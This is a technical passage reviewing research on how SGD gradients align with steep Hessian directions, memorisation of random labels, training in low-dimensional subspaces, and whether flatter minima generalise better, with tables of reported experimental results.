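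The lower cosine does not mean that the gradient had left the steep directions. Even a gradient entirely within those directions has a cosine below 1 if it is spread over eigenvectors with unequal eigenvalues. Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured the dominant subspace's share of the gradient directly in the MNIST network with random labels, and it rose quickly and stayed high, as it had with real labels. The comparison between real and random labels is also not well controlled, because the runs differ in settings such as batch size, learning rate and activation function.

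This result makes sense because the alignment comes from mini-batch noise and oscillation at the edge of stability. Both push the gradient into the steep directions, and neither requires the labels to be related to the images. The unchanged subspace of Belrose and Scherlis is no better for distinguishing the two cases, since it also stays similar when the labels are shuffled.

When Gur-Ari and colleagues computed the gradient and the Hessian on a test set, the cosine was again large for real labels, but not for random ones. With real labels, new images of a class presumably produce much the same gradients as the training images of that class. But this measurement needs labelled test images, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. The alignment on test data is therefore more likely a consequence of generalisation than an explanation of it.

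### How many random dimensions it takes to memorise labels

The intrinsic dimension passes the random-label test easily. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues used a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons and 959,610 weights. Its intrinsic dimension was about 750 with the real MNIST labels and 190,000 with shuffled labels, about 250 times as large. They had to use training accuracy for the shuffled labels, because accuracy on new images never rises above chance, but this change is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

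They also shuffled the labels of smaller training sets:

| Images with shuffled labels | Intrinsic dimension | Dimensions per label |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90,000 | 18.0 |
| 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 190,000 | 3.8 |

A counting argument shows that some increase was unavoidable. At 32 bits per coordinate, 750 coordinates hold 24,000 bits. Specifying 50,000 random ten-way labels with 90% accuracy takes about 2.5 bits per label, or about 127,000 bits in total. A 750-dimensional plane chosen in advance therefore almost certainly contains no network that has memorised the labels. By the same count, storing the labels requires at least about 4,000 dimensions, a minimum low enough to show that training in a random plane stores them very inefficiently.

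Larger sets need fewer dimensions per label, and Li, Farkhoor and colleagues suggest that the network builds a shared mechanism for memorising labels. The figures are close to a fixed 80,000 dimensions plus 2.2 per label, which would fit this idea, but three measurements are too few to establish a formula.

Random planes can also reduce overfitting when the labels are real. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test performance was smaller in planes with few dimensions than in ordinary training, but the network still overfitted in planes with many dimensions. Training in a plane of a suitable size gave a lower test loss than training all the weights, but only when they used little weight decay or dropout.

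Confining training to a small random plane prevents memorisation, but ordinary SGD is not confined in this way and can fit random labels. The intrinsic dimension is more useful as a description of the problem, because it shows that far more settings of the weights fit the real labels than fit random ones. This may help SGD find a good network without any confinement.

### Wrong labels in a trajectory subspace

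Li, Tan and colleagues tested whether training in a trajectory subspace protects a network from wrong labels. They gave random labels to a fixed share of the CIFAR-10 training images, then retrained the network in a plane fitted to checkpoints from an SGD run. The table gives the accuracy (%) on test images with correct labels.

| Share of labels randomised | SGD, end of training | SGD, best moment | Retrained in 20 dimensions | Retrained in 30 dimensions |
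|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49.0 | 73.4 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| 80% | 38.6 | 63.6 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| 90% | 24.8 | 49.3 | 50.5 | 51.0 |

An accuracy of 51% is possible with 90% random labels because the correct label is still the most common one in each class. A random choice among ten classes is right a tenth of the time, so about 19% of cat pictures are still labelled "cat", compared with about 9% for each wrong label. A network can therefore find the right answer by learning what similar images have in common, but not by memorising each label separately. SGD's final accuracy of 24.8% is not far above the 19% of labels that are correct.

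Li, Tan and colleagues attribute the robustness to the small number of degrees of freedom. That number alone does not rule out memorisation, because the subspace comes from a run that used the wrong labels, and even a single direction chosen after such a run could lead to a network that has memorised them all. If the subspace were chosen independently of the labels, thirty numbers would certainly be too few to memorise tens of thousands of wrong ones. The number of dimensions also made little difference from 20 upwards. With 80% random labels, accuracy was 68.6%, 68.5% and 68.6% in 20, 30 and 40 dimensions, and a few points lower in 10.

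Early stopping probably accounts for most of the benefit. With 90% random labels, retraining in 30 dimensions beat SGD's final result by 26.2 percentage points, but stopping SGD at its best point would have gained 24.5. At the other two noise levels, early stopping gives more than four-fifths of the benefit. SGD evidently learns the common patterns first and memorises the wrong labels later. In their other CIFAR-10 experiments, Li, Tan and colleagues took checkpoints from the first 30 to 80 epochs, before the learning rate fell. If they did the same here, the subspace would consist mainly of directions SGD moved in before it had memorised much.

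Retraining in the plane has a practical advantage over early stopping because it does not require choosing when to stop. Li, Tan and colleagues found the best point to stop SGD by using the test accuracy, which would not be available in practice, and even a validation set might contain wrong labels. Retraining in the plane also kept its accuracy when all the labels were correct, whereas early stopping lost some.

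Retraining still beat SGD's best moment by 2 to 5 points, which weight averaging might explain. Each checkpoint reflects the mini-batches the network has just seen, including their wrong labels, and combining checkpoints cancels part of this influence. Li, Tan and colleagues had already suggested noise reduction as one reason retraining slightly beat SGD on clean labels.

Two comparisons would distinguish between these explanations. The first averages the same checkpoints without retraining, and the second fits the plane to checkpoints saved after SGD has memorised the labels. Retraining in this later plane should still resist wrong labels if low dimension is what matters, but not if early stopping is. Li, Tan and colleagues report neither comparison.

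Whatever the reason for the gain, ordinary SGD did not have this protection. It started from the same kind of random weights and ended at 24.8%, so it must have reached weights that retraining in the plane did not find. The order in which SGD learns things looks more important here than any limit on the weights it can reach. This agrees with Wilson's view that generalisation depends more on which solutions a learner favours than on how many it could reach.

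### Training without the steep directions from the start

Song and colleagues removed the steep directions only after the gradient had aligned with them, so SGD could already have learned something useful in them. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, removed them from the first step onward. They trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs with batches of 50, and recomputed the k steepest directions every ten steps. The table gives test accuracy (%) when they estimated the Hessian from 500 of the images.

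| Network | Learning rate | SGD | Without 1 direction | Without 5 | Without 10 | Without 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 39.67 | 39.55 | 39.00 | 38.86 | 38.40 |
| Fully connected | 0.05 | 39.67 | 39.38 | 35.07 | 38.12 | 18.05 |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 40.84 | 41.12 | 39.74 | 29.74 | 29.40 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 41.98 | 41.64 | 39.39 | 42.43 | 42.29 |
| Convolutional | 0.01 | 54.83 | 54.37 | 34.61 | 53.52 | 52.76 |

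At the lowest learning rate for each network, removing ten directions changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Steps in the steep directions are therefore not necessary for generalisation in these networks, even early in training. However, the baseline accuracy is poor because 5,000 images is a small training set for this task, so a benefit that appears only in accurate networks would not show up.

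Zakarin and Singh found that bulk-only training often became unstable at higher learning rates, with the loss spiking or diverging. This happened across different architectures, activation functions and loss functions. A poor estimate of the steep directions may have contributed to some failures. When the Hessian was computed from all 5,000 images, the fully connected network trained without ten directions reached 38.4% and 39.5% at the two higher rates. But Zakarin and Singh saw little overall effect from the number of images used for the Hessian.

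The convolutional network's low accuracy when trained without five directions is harder to explain. A ten-class network has nine or ten outlier directions, which can rotate among themselves between updates of the projection. Removing only five would leave some of the steep directions in the training steps, and the mixture of those kept and lost would change over time. This may be the cause, but the fully connected network had no such problem at a learning rate of 0.1.

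To find the source of the instability, Zakarin and Singh tracked the 21 largest eigenvalues during training on 5,000 MNIST images. With SGD, they rose and then levelled off. With bulk-only training that removed 20 directions, all of them kept rising. The 21st probably matters most for stability, because it belongs to the most sharply curved direction in which the steps still move the weights. Once it exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, steps in that direction overshoot by more each time.

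The length of the gradient also grew during bulk-only training, though it usually shrinks as the loss falls. This may be partly because bulk-only training doesn't correct displacements in the steep directions. If the weights are a distance x from the valley floor in a direction with curvature λ, the gradient in that direction is λx, so it grows with the curvature even when x stays the same.

Zakarin and Singh also varied when they removed one of the two parts. When dominant-only training began at step 30 of an MNIST run, it made progress for only about 20 more steps. Bulk-only training was slower than SGD during this early phase, but from most starting points it ended with a lower training loss. The final loss was lowest when bulk-only training began within the first 30 steps. The steep directions therefore speed up the very beginning of training, but removing them did no lasting harm to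 the training loss.

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Zakarin and Singh kept both parts of each step and changed their relative size. Larger bulk steps gave a lower training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from runs in which the dominant part was relatively large. They concluded that the dominant part supports generalisation. The evidence for this is mixed. Some of their runs with larger bulk steps also had competitive test accuracy. And when Zhou and colleagues enlarged the bulk steps in much better image classifiers, the networks matched the baseline's test accuracy in a quarter of the epochs.

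### Why steps in steep directions lower the sharpness

If the dominant part does help, it may do so through its effect on curvature. Song and colleagues tracked the sharpness of their fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images. The sharpness rose under SGD, fell under dominant-only training, and rose faster under bulk-only training than under SGD. They explain the faster rise by treating the change under SGD as roughly the sum of the changes from the two parts, so that removing the dominant part removes a change that lowers the sharpness.

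A valley whose walls get steeper along its length shows how a step across the valley can do this. Let the loss be

L = ½S(y)x²

where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and the curvature S increases by 10 for each unit of y. Suppose that S is 100 and that noise has pushed x to 0.1. With S′ = 10 for the slope of S, the gradient is

(Sx, ½S′x²) = (10, 0.05)

The curvature changes with y, so the Hessian has an off-diagonal entry S′x = 1, which tilts the steepest direction slightly away from the x axis, to about (1, 0.01). The projection of the gradient onto this direction is about (10, 0.1), and the remainder, the bulk part, is about (0, −0.05).

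A step goes against the gradient, so the three kinds of training move y differently:

- An ordinary step lowers y by 0.05η, which reduces the sharpness.
- A dominant-only step lowers y by 0.1η, which reduces it twice as much.
- A bulk-only step raises y by 0.05η, which increases it.

If x is −0.1 instead, the steepest direction tilts the other way and all three changes in y stay the same. So the noise pushes x to both sides of the valley, but its effects on the sharpness add up. In a real network, progress along the valley floor also changes the sharpness, usually raising it. Under SGD this rise can outweigh the reduction from the noise, as it did in the MNIST network.

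Damian and colleagues described a similar mechanism at the edge of stability, called self-stabilisation, in which oscillation takes the place of noise. Song and colleagues suggest that the dominant part of an SGD step comes mainly from noise, while the bulk part behaves more like noiseless gradient descent. Earlier theories also predicted that SGD noise moves the weights towards flatter regions, but only once the training loss is near zero. In the MNIST network, the sharpness fell well before that point.

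### Whether flatter solutions generalise better

This suggests another way the steep directions might improve generalisation, even if learning does not take place there. Noise would steer training towards flatter solutions, which would do better on new data. One reason to expect flatter solutions to do better is that the loss on new data should have roughly the same shape as the training loss, but with its minimum in a slightly different place. If the two minima are a distance e apart along a direction with curvature λ, the trained weights have an extra loss of about ½λe² on new data, which is smaller when the minimum is flatter.

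Flat directions also need less precise weights, which shortens a network's description. If the curvature of a direction falls to a quarter, its coordinate can have twice the error for the same rise in loss, which saves one bit. But doing this for ten steep directions saves only ten bits, while the codes used to derive error bounds for image classifiers are thousands of bits long. Flattening would have to extend far beyond the dominant subspace to tighten such a bound noticeably.

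There is evidence that flatness and generalisation are linked. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) traces much of the interest in this link to a 2017 finding by Keskar and colleagues that larger batches tended to increase both sharpness and error on new data. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared many proposed measures of generalisation in a large experiment and found that those based on sharpness correlated most strongly with it. Methods that look for flat solutions, such as SAM, often improve test accuracy too.

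One objection is that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but makes the curvature along the outgoing weights 100 times as large. As *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts, Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in 2017 to show that a network can be made arbitrarily sharp without generalising any worse. Other researchers responded with sharpness measures that rescaling does not change, and these again correlated with generalisation.

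The correlation was much weaker in modern networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling were not good indicators of generalisation. The correlation was clearly positive in some restricted settings, such as among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with particular ways of altering and mixing the training images. It disappeared when all the models were compared together, and it was much lower among vision transformers, even within groups trained in the same way. This could explain why earlier experiments disagreed with later ones, since a measure can rank similar networks correctly and still fail across different kinds.

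A better measure of flatness might restore the correlation, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one. But its review of earlier work also mentions a 2023 theoretical result that no such measure can entirely avoid: in some settings flatness provably implies generalisation, while in others even the flattest models do not generalise. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds a related limit for SGD with large steps, which can settle only where the curvature is low enough. For the networks the paper studies, a bound on the error of every flat solution that fits the training data is uninformative once the permitted curvature exceeds a certain level.

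Correlations also cannot show whether flatness causes good generalisation. Grokking is useful for testing this because the network first memorises its training data and only later learns a solution that works on new data. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to change the flatness during such runs. Flatness was not necessary for generalisation and did not reliably produce it, but stronger pressure towards flat solutions made the network generalise much sooner. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) had argued from grokking experiments that flatness is necessary, so the question remains in dispute.

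*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* also constructs an example in which flatness cannot be the deciding factor. A two-layer ReLU network can fit the data either by memorising it or by using structure that the examples share, and both solutions have the same total curvature, measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. With enough examples, the solution that uses shared structure has smaller weights, because it does not need separate weights for each example. A preference for small weights would then pick the better solution.

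Bulk-only training gives more direct evidence about the steep directions, since it removes the noise along them and lets the sharpness rise. If that noise were an important cause of generalisation, test accuracy should suffer. In the preliminary MNIST test, accuracy tracked SGD's, and in the stable CIFAR-10 runs the differences were small. But the networks were small, and the comparison works best at low learning rates, where SGD's noise has the least effect. When Zakarin and Singh raised the learning rate of the convolutional network from 0.001 to 0.01, SGD's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.8%, although the slower run may not have finished learning. At high learning rates, the dominant part may help indirectly, by keeping the curvature low enough for large steps in the bulk to stay stable.
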